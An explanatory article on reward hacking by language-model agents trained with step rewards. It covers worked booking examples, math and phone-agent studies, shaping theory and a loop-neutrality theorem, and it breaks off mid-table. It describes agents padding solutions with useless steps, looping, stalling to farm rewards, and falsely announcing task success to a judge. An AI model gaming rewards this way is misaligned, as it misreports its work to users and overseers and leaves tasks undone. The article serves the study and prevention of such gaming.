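# How Web and Tool-Use Agents Game Learned Step Rewards

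## What a step reward is and what counts as gaming it

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser or an app for someone by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling. A tool-use agent calls other programs, such as a search engine, a command line or an airline's booking system. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Some developers give a single reward at the end, for a finished task. Others also give one after every step, using a second model that estimates whether the step made progress. These step rewards can speed up training, but they depend on whether a step appears to make progress, so an agent can learn to take steps that only appear to. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

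### Steps, trajectories and returns

A step is one turn of the agent, made up of what it observes, the reasoning it writes, and the action it takes or the tool call it makes. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent trained at Apple. At each step, the agent receives the task, a screenshot, a history of its earlier plans and whatever remains of the last plan. It writes its reasoning and a plan for the current screen. A separate model turns that plan into an action, which can be a tap, a swipe, typed text, a question to the user, or a declaration that the task is complete. Then the screen changes and the next step begins. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes others that observe the text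 or underlying structure of a web page.

The full sequence of steps in one attempt is a trajectory. The model in training, which chooses the actions, is the policy. Training tries to raise the policy's return, meaning the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Many set-ups count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A point earned at the sixth step adds only 0.59 to the return when the discount factor γ is 0.9, whereas every point counts in full when γ is 1.

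The simplest scheme uses an outcome reward, which is 1 at the end if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. This works well enough on short tasks. But according to Hu and colleagues, realistic interface tasks take 50 to 200 steps, and a single number at the end gives very little information about any one step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing success and failure back to particular actions, gives the example of an agent that makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of correct actions, which receive the same penalty as the mistake.

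GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, illustrates the problem. It runs several attempts at the same task and calculates a group-normalised advantage for each by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. In the basic version, every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

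An outcome reward discourages the correct steps in failed attempts and encourages the incorrect steps in successful ones. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human-labeled steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. Annotators judged 64.3% of the steps correct in failed attempts at BFCL, a set of tool-calling tasks. In successful attempts at HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several look-ups, they judged 14.0% of the steps incorrect.

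A step reward scores each step for its apparent correctness or progress. The score may come from a step reward model trained for this purpose, known in the literature as a process reward model (PRM). It may also come from a judge, which is a language or vision-language model prompted or trained to score a step or a whole trajectory. Duan and colleagues' judge compares the screenshots before and after each action, alongside the task, the plan and the agent's reasoning. It returns "success", "fail" or "overcomplete", which means the agent kept acting after the task was done. Designers usually keep the outcome reward as well. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the reward for a step is the outcome reward plus the average of several independent scores for that step.

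### Three kinds of scorer

Two scorers can measure different things about the same step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates scores for a step's value from scores for its correctness.

Value means the chance of eventual success. To estimate it, developers stop a trajectory partway, let a policy finish it many times, and count the successes. If six of ten continuations from a booking page end in a reservation, that point in the trajectory has an estimated value of 0.6. According to *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), Choudhury (2025) used such continuations to build training targets for an agent's step reward model. The estimate depends on which policy finishes the trajectory, because a strong policy may recover from a mistake and make it look harmless.

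A correctness scorer rates the step itself. Fan and colleagues label a step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. For tool calls, the annotation rules in *ToolPRMBench* (2026) count a step as incorrect if it uses the wrong tool or the wrong parameters, gives the user an incorrect response, or skips a required milestone. Liu and colleagues note that correctness differs from value, because a correct step may not make success more likely. For example, an agent that accurately reads the same opening hours for the third time makes no error but gets no closer to completing the task.

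The remaining kind of step reward scores progress towards subgoals. *WebOperator* (2025), which uses its scorer to choose between possible actions, draws up a checklist from the user's instruction and the first page, then scores each action by how well it contributes to the items. Designers also combine different kinds of step reward. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes AgentPRM as scoring both the "promise" of a step and its "progress".

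### A table for four on Friday at 7 pm

Suppose a user asks an agent to reserve a table for four on Friday at 7 pm through a restaurant's website. A scorer gives one point for each step that appears to make progress, and an outcome check adds four points for a reservation. An honest run goes as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the restaurant's website | 1 |
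| 2 | Opens the booking page | 1 |
| 3 | Sets the party size to four | 1 |
| 4 | Sets the date to Friday and the time to 7 pm | 1 |
| 5 | Presses "Reserve"; the site shows a booking number | 1 |
| 6 | Tells the user that the reservation is confirmed | 1 |
| End | The outcome check finds the reservation | 4 |

That makes ten points, without discounting. Now give the scorer some plausible blind spots.

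If the step reward scores each step with no record of the earlier ones, opening the booking page earns a point every time. The agent can go back to the menu, which earns nothing, open the booking page again, and repeat this until the attempt ends. With a limit of 30 steps, it collects 16 points without booking a table. With a discount factor of 0.9, the run that books the table would again score higher, 7.0 to 5.5.

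The scorer might instead check only that the date field holds a valid date, so Saturday would pass even if the user asked for Friday. If Friday at 7 pm is full, an honest agent earns three points before finding no slot, and no more for telling the user so. An agent that enters Saturday earns all six step points, plus the final four if the outcome check looks only for a booking number.

Agents can also gain points easily by searching. Looking up the restaurant's opening hours seems useful, so a scorer that credits relevant tool calls will give points for the search even if no later step uses the answer. Ten such unused searches add ten points, whether or not the run otherwise games the reward.

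Finally, the agent can fill in the form and write "reservation confirmed" before pressing the button. If the outcome check is a judge that reads only the agent's account, it may accept the claim. This is a false success, a failed run that a judge accepts as completed. It earns four points for the first four steps, one for the announcement and four at the end, for a total of nine. An honest run earns ten if the button works. But if the site requires a card number half the time and the agent has none, honest runs average only seven points, so the agent could learn to claim success falsely.

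### Gaming and its neighbours

Gaming is behaviour, reinforced by training, that raises the measured reward without advancing the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists related terms, including reward gaming and specification gaming, and traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the paper, a high score tends to go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that the scorer's training data hardly covered. Over-optimisation occurs when training goes on so long that the score keeps rising while true success falls.

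Formal definitions are stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first, defining reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a stand-in "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that this almost never holds, because across all possible randomised policies it requires one of the two reward functions to be constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the trained policy earns less true reward than the starting policy it is measured against. An agent that books the right table but has learned to add ten unnecessary searches would not meet either definition, since the true reward never drops. It still counts as gaming in the broader sense, because the searches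 earn reward and do nothing for the task.

Ordinary incompetence can look like gaming. An agent may enter Saturday because it misread the calendar, for example. It is gaming only if training made the behaviour more common because it earned reward. Fan and colleagues found that the smallest of their five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. This was not gaming, since nobody had trained the agent against the step labels. But using the share of correct steps as a reward might well teach other agents to quit early.

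Harmless detours are not gaming either. A valid link sometimes returns an error page, and an agent on an unfamiliar site has to look around. Fan and colleagues created the 0 label so that a scorer would not penalize necessary exploration.

A judge can also make errors that no policy has yet exploited. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps. That percentage alone doesn't establish whether the judge is good enough for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model has to stay reliable on the outputs the policy is likely to produce as it is optimised. A judge with scattered errors may do less damage than a more accurate one that fails on a single kind of output the policy can produce at will.

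### Three conditions for gaming

For gaming to take hold, the scorer has to err in the agent's favour, the policy has to be able to find the error, and exploiting it has to pay more than finishing the task. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, provide a theoretical basis for these conditions. They study a much simplified policy that picks one complete output from a fixed list. In the cleanest version of their model, training changes the policy's preference for an output y at the rate

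π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its measured reward, and V is the average measured reward under the current policy.

The first factor affects whether the agent finds the error. If the agent almost never announces a reservation early, a generous score for doing so hardly affects training. Shang and colleagues prove that when wrongly scored outputs are rare enough at the start, training on the flawed reward stays close to training on the true one for a given length of time. But the outputs must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee is of little use for long runs.

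The second factor is how a bad output's score compares with the best output's. If the bad output scores higher, maximising the score can lead directly to reward hacking. But an output can also cause problems when it scores somewhat less than the best one. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The policy first concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output was rarer at the start. Shang and colleagues show that a bad output with a mediocre score can trap a policy in the same way. So the false confirmation that earns nine points is a danger even where a real reservation reliably earns ten, if the agent seldom reaches the button. This theory leaves out the fact that real agents act over many steps, so it is better as a guide to where problems will arise than as a forecast.

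### Three grades of evidence

The strongest evidence of gaming comes from training a policy against a scorer and observing the score rise while success does not. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) did this for competition mathematics, with the step reward model's score as the only reward. Against a scorer that estimates the chance of success, the policy learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions, and the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average score on new problems from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Against a scorer that looks for the first wrong step, the policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains nothing that could be wrong. It received a perfect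 score with an accuracy of zero. The experiments involved no websites or tools, so the percentages do not carry over to agents.

Evidence is weaker when designers only anticipate gaming and warn against it, or block it before training starts. For instance, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Such warnings are often sensible, but they don't show how often the gaming happens. If designers never train an agent with the loophole open, nobody learns whether the agent would have used it.

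The third grade is inference from a judge's errors. Fan and colleagues found that judges are biased towards +1 and often wrongly score neutral steps as progress. This meets the first condition for gaming but doesn't show whether the other two hold. An agent trained with such a judge could collect points for neutral steps. Whether it did would depend on how often it happened to take them and how the reward for finishing a task compared.

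## Repeating correct but useless steps: the mathematics experiment and the arithmetic of loops

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a small language model for each correct-looking step in a mathematics solution, and the model learned to write steps that didn't help solve the problem. Its behavior resembled that of the imaginary restaurant agent that keeps reopening the booking page. The experiment shows, in an unusually simple setting, how useless steps can increase the total reward when step scores are added up. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way, because the model used no websites or tools and each step was just a line of written reasoning.

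### A solution worth 146 points

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the return to expect from each point. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the return for a solution of K steps was

return = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K + 5 × correct

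where s₁ is the step reward model's score for the first step, and so on, and "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Each score lies between 0 and 1.

To label steps for the step reward model, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, finish each partial solution eight times. They counted a step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer, so even a step that contributes nothing can be labeled correct.

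Before training, the policy solved 24.90% of the test problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training on the correctness reward alone raised this to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after the first of five passes through the training questions and fell further in later passes. The solutions also became much longer, with many more steps.

One of these solutions answers a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", without doing any of it. These lines scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total return was 146.42. Since no step can earn more than 1 and a right answer earns only 5, the solution must have had more than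 140 steps. In other samples, the steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

The researchers also padded solutions by hand to see what the scorer would reward without any training. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done" to the end of one version and repeated a step from the middle in another. Both versions received far higher returns than the original solution. Two common remedies for long outputs didn't solve the problem. With a fixed penalty for each step, both kinds of padding still scored higher than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed, because repeating the final sentence enough times still raised the score above the original's.

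### Why padding pays

If a solution has return R, inserting a step that scores s and leaves the answer unchanged makes the return R + s. Because s is an estimated probability, it can't be negative and is practically never zero, so the extra step practically always increases the return. Inserting n such steps adds n × s, and only the maximum length of a solution limits the total.

With the weights in this experiment, six useless steps scored at 0.93 add 5.58 points, more than a right answer. At 0.13, it takes 39 steps. Useless steps can therefore increase the total reward even when the scorer rates them poorly. The step "nothing" got a very low score but still added to the total, because scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are never negative. A discount factor below 1 would cap the sum, but each extra step would still add to it.

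Rescaling the scores so that some become negative only delayed the drop in accuracy here. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five. Presumably the policy could still produce useless steps that scored above average.

The same problem appeared later in a model that critiques other models' answers. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model received a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers changed the judge's prompt to make it check for repeated arguments before scoring.

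### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of limiting what a solution can collect. The first, called Clip, replaces each step's score with

min(s − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 now earns 0, and one that scores 0.13 loses 0.77. Over a whole solution, the step rewards sum to minus the total shortfall below η, which can never be more than zero. A hundred extra steps at 0.98 add nothing, and a hundred at 0.13 cost 77 points.

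Delta instead subtracts neighboring scores. In a solution of K steps, the reward for step k is

- s_k − s_{k+1}, if k is less than K − 1
- s_k, if k = K − 1
- 0, if k = K

The last step gets no step reward because the correctness reward already covers it. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so a step earns more when the following step scores worse. The reason for this seemingly backwards sign is that the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7 (nothing is subtracted from the fourth score) and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Adding a hundred useless steps in the middle would leave the total at 0.9.

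PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. In the example, the rewards from the third step onwards sum to 0.6, the third step's own score. So each step before the last gets credit for its own score and the correctness of the answer, regardless of the later steps' scores.

These are the accuracies on MATH, in percent. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks at random according to its probabilities.

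| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness and step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both methods undid the damage but added little to what the correctness reward achieved alone. When the researchers applied Clip and Delta together to six models, greedy accuracy ranged from 0.42 points lower to 0.86 points higher than with the correctness reward alone.

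Under Delta alone, every step except the last gets credit for its own score, so at any point PPO slightly favors writing another step over finishing. Applying Clip first removes this incentive by making every score zero or negative. That may be why combining the two gave the best greedy accuracy, although it beat Delta alone by only 0.76 points.

### Scoring the worst step, and the opposite failure

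A solution can also be scored by its weakest step, since adding steps never raises the minimum. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared this with summing step scores, again in mathematics, using a step reward model that gives negative scores to wrong steps. Under the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5 before training. It had learned to talk about how to approach a problem without solving it, because thinking steps earned positive scores and wrong calculations earned negative ones. Negative scores for errors therefore don't stop this kind of gaming.

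With worst-step scoring, training stayed stable for 200 updates and the average rose to 49.3. At around update 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the step reward model alone. Worst-step scoring rewards leaving out risky steps, though it doesn't reward adding extra ones. The step reward model also reads from left to right, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect the missing solution. When they added a correctness reward for 800 of the 8,000 training problems, training remained stable and the average reached 53.3.

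In another variant, the researchers compared each solution with a baseline that happened to penalize having more steps. The model then put everything into a single enormous step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

Repetition can also occur with a correctness reward. In another run, with the process rewards doubled, the policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

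Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) met both failures in *ScalePRM* when they tried different ways to average step scores. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the scorer judged correct, and the policy learned to add steps. For example, a solution with three correct steps out of four has a share of 0.75, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95. Another reward divided each step's +1 or −1 by the number of steps, so a correct step earned a full point in a one-step solution but only a tenth of a point in a ten-step solution. The policy reduced its solutions to one step.

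Developers can also phase the step reward out before the policy learns to exploit it. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this with an agent that uses media tools to edit film trailers. With a constant weight on the judge's step scores, the agent made more and more redundant tool calls, and its step rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. When the researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, the agent scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 when trained on the outcome reward alone.

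### Paying for changes in progress

The methods so far differ in how they combine step scores. An older method scores the situation the agent is in and rewards the agent for the change in score from one situation to the next.

The problem it addresses predates language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Seminar slides by Klassen (2016) give a numerical version. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. With no time limit, repeating the round trip earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer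 also subtracts 3 points for each move away, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the designer adds the reward

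γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based reward shaping. Whatever the potential is, adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best. The paper also proves that any other added reward may change the best policy in some environments.

To see why it works, add up the extra rewards over a trajectory. Each situation's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With γ = 1, everything cancels except

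Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If the potential at the end is always zero, this leaves −Φ(start). This term is the same for every policy, so adding it to their returns can't change how the policies rank.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states two conditions for this guarantee. The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential at the end must be zero. Suppose a developer breaks the first condition by setting the shaping reward to new progress minus old progress while training with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that raises its progress from 0 to 0.6 and then undoes the work receives 0.6 and then loses 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It gains 0.06 for achieving nothing and can repeat the loop. With the correct formula, it would receive 0.54 and lose 0.54.

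### The loop theorem

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, proved a simpler result about loops in November 2026. Suppose that progress is a number between 0 and 1, and that the reward for a step depends only on the progress before it and the progress after it. Write this reward as F(old, new). The reward is "loop-neutral" if an agent whose progress returns to where it started always earns a total of zero, whatever happened on the way. The theorem holds that F is loop-neutral if and only if there is some function h such that

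F(old, new) = h(new) − h(old)

One direction follows from the cancellation in the previous section. If each step's reward is a difference in h, the rewards around a loop sum to h(start) − h(start), which is zero.

The proof of the other direction uses three short loops. Assume F is loop-neutral, and define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to progress x.

- Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0, and therefore h(0) = 0.
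- Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0. Falling from x to 0 must therefore earn −h(x).
- Going from 0 to a, then to b, then back to 0 is also a loop, so h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0. Rearranging gives F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

The proof assumes that later rewards count in full, and it covers only rewards that depend on progress. These rewards don't penalize loops. An agent that goes in a circle gains no reward and loses only the steps it could have used to finish.

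The most obvious alternative is to reward the agent with its current level of progress at every step. This isn't loop-neutral, because an agent at 0.8 receives another 0.8 each time it does nothing. In a task with a 20-step limit and five equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, an agent that completes the first four immediately and then waits collects 20 × 0.8 = 16 points. An agent that advances steadily and finishes at step 20 collects 10.5. Under the difference reward, the waiting agent gets a total of 0.8 and the finisher gets 1.

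### How ViStep-RL measures progress, and what it gained

Chen and colleagues train agents that use visual tools to work through a series of images. In one type of task, the agent reads the text in several images and must later say which image contained a certain word. It sees only the current image, so it has to save notes and look them up.

A program, not a learned model, measures the agent's progress. Each task comes with a graph of subgoals, such as reading a text, saving it with its source, finding the note again and giving the answer. A subgoal passes if the agent has evidence for it and has completed everything it depends on. Progress is the share of subgoals that pass, with some partial credit for retrieving the right notes. If the agent corrupts a note, the program withdraws credit for that note and everything based on it. The reward for a step is the change in progress, minus a penalty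 for errors equal to the value of an average subgoal.

The main measure is strict completion, which requires a correct answer and valid evidence for every subgoal. On 200 test tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ViStep-RL reached 60.0%, compared with 48.5% for the same model trained with GRPO on final answers alone. Part of this gain came from ViStep-RL also giving each action its own weight in training. With that weighting held fixed, the progress reward raised completion from 53.5% to 60.0%.

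A comparison of three versions of a smaller model comes closer to testing the theorem. All three had the same starting model and training budget, and the researchers tested them on 500 tasks.

| Progress reward | Strict completion |
|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% |
| None | 23.8% |
| Current progress, paid at every step | 22.6% |

Rewarding the level of progress led to lower completion rates than not rewarding it. One would expect this if agents learned to hold on to partial progress, but completion rates alone can't show that they did. The gap between the first and last rows was 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6), so the effect is probably real but may be small.

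### How small additions bring loops back

A designer can easily lose this protection. For example, in *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) gave a slide-making tool-use agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the presentation's quality score. They described this as potential-based shaping and cited its guarantee, but they also added 0.01 for every successful tool call and subtracted 0.02 for every failed one.

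After 200 training updates, the agent finished 95.8% of its assignments, with an average quality of 0.724. After 300, it took two useful actions in an attempt and then made 33 calls to review_deck, a tool that reports on the state of the presentation and always succeeds. After 1,000, it called review_deck on all 35 turns of an attempt and made no slides. Since every call succeeded, it collected a reward of 35 × 0.01 = 0.35.

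A presentation with a quality of 0.724 would have earned about twice as much as the loop. The agent settled on reviewing because it was the safest behavior available, not the highest-scoring one, since every other tool could fail and lose points. This resembles the simulation in which a policy got stuck on a mediocre output. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame their decisions to use no penalty for drifting from the original model and to compare only two attempts at a time. Without those choices, the bonus may not have been enough to cause the collapse, but in theory it is enough to void the guarantee. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which proves a version of the shaping theorem for language-model agents, also shows that rewarding particular patterns of action can change which policy is best.

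Capping the differences can also let an agent gain reward from a loop. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards software agents for changes in a potential that depends partly on how many tests pass, and argues that such rewards "naturally prevent reward hacking". For agents that write a whole code repository, it also caps the change counted in one step, apparently at 3 tests for gains and 6 for losses. Suppose an agent repairs nine tests, three per step, and then breaks all nine in one step. It gains 9 and loses only 6, for a net reward of 3 before weighting. Nobody has reported an agent doing this, and breaking nine tests at once might be hard to do repeatedly. But the theorem implies that some loop of this kind must exist, because a capped difference can't generally be written as h(new) − h(old).

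One-time bonuses for milestones avoid rewarding an agent repeatedly for the same step. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that they can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

### What happens when the estimate of progress is wrong

Even an exact difference reward depends on the estimate of progress. Suppose that the restaurant agent has opened the booking page and its true progress is 0.2. It writes "reservation confirmed" without pressing the button, and the scorer believes it and raises its estimate to 0.8. The agent receives

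0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

If a later check finds no reservation and lowers the estimate back to 0.2, the agent loses the 0.6 it gained. If nothing corrects the estimate before the attempt ends, the agent keeps the 0.6, and loop neutrality doesn't help because there was no loop.

The difference reward limits the damage. Chen and colleagues show that errors in estimated progress add up to the error at the end minus the error at the start, which here is 0.6 however long the attempt lasts. If the scorer instead rewarded the current level of progress at every step, the same mistake would add 0.6 each time, or 6 points over ten steps. Chen and colleagues' program is also harder to fool than a judge that reads the agent's claims, because it looks for evidence from successful tool calls. Developers who use learned progress labels for screens don't have that protection.

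In principle, a designer can cancel the 0.6 gain by setting the potential to zero at the end, as the 1999 guarantee requires. The honest agent then loses 0.2 when the attempt ends, and the dishonest one loses 0.8. Counting from the false claim, the dishonest agent's total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, the same as for an honest agent that made no progress. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is accurate.

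This only works if the training algorithm connects the final deduction to the earlier claim. An algorithm that credits each action only with its immediate reward would reinforce the claim with a reward of 0.6 and assign the 0.8 deduction to whichever action came last. Group normalisation also weakens the guarantee. *TACO* (2026), which rewards tool use by how much it improves a trial answer, uses it and therefore presents the shaping theorem as an argument for its design rather than a guarantee for the whole method.

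Shaping also leaves the outcome reward unchanged, so an agent that fools the final judge still gets the four points for completing the task, even if it gives back the 0.6.

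## Prolonging phone tasks to collect step rewards

Adding up step scores also led a phone agent to prolong its tasks. Duan and colleagues trained the agent on live iOS apps, and in one run it learned to keep collecting rewards for steps that looked correct when it could have finished the task and stopped. After they redesigned the reward, the new agents did better than agents trained without step rewards on two of three benchmarks. But they changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what fixed the problem, or how completely.

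### The planner and its two judges

Reinforcement learning changed only the planner, the model that writes the reasoning and the plan for each screen. The model that turns those plans into taps and swipes stayed fixed. The planner began as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues first trained it to imitate human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on virtual iPhones in the cloud, up to 512 at a time.

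Two of Google's Gemini models supplied the rewards, so the researchers didn't need a recorded solution for every task. The step judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, runs after every action and receives the current step, the earlier actions and its own verdicts on those actions. It marks a step "success" if the screenshots show progress towards the task and the agent's reasoning and action both fit what was on the screen. It marks any action taken after the task is done "overcomplete" and every other step "fail", including steps where the agent misread the screen but made progress by accident. The judge also checks for failed actions that the agent keeps repeating.

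A separate judge handles questions to the user, checking from the current screenshot that the agent really lacks the information it asks for.

The terminal judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, rates the whole attempt using the last three screenshots, the full list of actions and the step judge's verdicts. It returns "success", "fail" or "blocked_complete". The last of these means that the agent did everything it could before meeting an obstacle such as a paywall. Since the terminal judge receives the step verdicts, a long series of steps wrongly judged successful might also sway its rating, but Duan and colleagues don't test this.

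The step judge is harder to fool than the imaginary restaurant scorer because it has a record of earlier steps, which the scorer lacked. That record should help it catch an agent that keeps tapping a button that does nothing. It is less clear that the record helps with steps that work but don't advance the task. An agent asked to put a pair of shoes in a shopping cart could keep opening different pairs and reading their reviews, with a plausible reason each time. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), also about phone agents, warns that agents can earn step rewards for actions that are executable but futile.

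### The run with stretched attempts

The problem appeared in a GRPO run. Each update used 32 tasks, with four attempts per task, a limit of 30 steps per attempt and no discounting. Each step that the judge marked as successful earned 1 point. Completing the task earned 10, and reaching an unavoidable obstacle earned 5. Everything else earned zero, including wrong actions, acting after completion and running out of steps. The return could range from 0 to 40.

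Duan and colleagues observed the behavior in training, but it is unclear how common or severe it was. They don't report learning curves for this run, the average length or the share of attempts affected, and they don't describe what the agent did with the extra steps.

The reward settings explain why an agent would prolong a task. An agent that completes a task in 8 good steps earns 18 points, 8 for the steps and 10 for finishing. An agent that never finishes but gets the judge's approval for all 30 steps earns 30, and even 19 approved steps would earn it more than the first agent. Finishing earns more than 30 points only if the task takes over 20 good steps.

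GRPO then pushes the policy toward stalling. Suppose two of the four attempts at a task finish in 8 steps and the other two stall for 30 approved steps. The average return is 24 and the standard deviation is 6, so the stalled attempts get an advantage of +1 and the finished ones get −1. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts less likely, including the action that completed the task.

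Duan and colleagues also blame the lack of negative rewards, since a harmful step earned the same zero as a neutral one. That may have slowed learning, but penalties for wrong actions wouldn't have stopped an agent from stalling with steps that the judge approved.

### Discounting the steps but not the ending

For the later runs, the researchers switched to PPO and changed how the rewards add up. The return from step t became

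return = R + r_t + ½r_{t+1} + ¼r_{t+2} + …

where R is the terminal reward and r_t is the step reward at step t. PPO credits the action at step t with this return minus the return that its second network, the critic, had predicted. The terminal reward counts in full at every step, however far away the end is, while a step reward three steps ahead counts for only an eighth. However many steps the judge approves, their discounted sum stays below 2.

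Duan and colleagues call this asymmetric discounting. If they had discounted the terminal reward at the same rate, it would have added almost nothing at the early steps. At the first step of an 8-step attempt, a terminal reward of 2 would be worth 2 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.016. Discounting the step rewards also simplifies the critic's prediction task, because the critic no longer has to predict how many points the agent will collect far in the future.

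They also added penalties and made the reward for success much smaller:

| Event | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Step judged a success | +1 | 0.5 |
| Step judged a fail, or a plan that can't be matched to the screen | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty plan, or output cut off at the length limit | −1 | 0.5 |
| Acting after the task is complete ("overcomplete") | −2 | 0.5 |
| Completing the task and declaring it complete | +2 | none |
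| Reaching an unavoidable obstacle | +0.5 | none |
| Using up all the steps | −0.75 | none |
| Declaring the task complete when it isn't | −1 | none |
| Ending on empty or unreadable output | −2 | none |

The paper's appendix describes wrong actions as earning negative rewards under this scheme, but an ordinary failed step earns zero. Duan and colleagues left such steps unpunished so that the agent could explore without losing reward.

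### An illustration with 8 steps and 30

Imagine a task that takes 8 good steps, with the study's limit of 30, and a judge that approves every step. One agent finishes at step 8, another stalls until it runs out of steps, and a third wastes 22 steps but finishes at step 30. The new rewards give them these returns, counted from the first step:

| Agent | Without discounting | With step rewards discounted at 0.5 |
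|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 1.99 + 2 = 3.99 |
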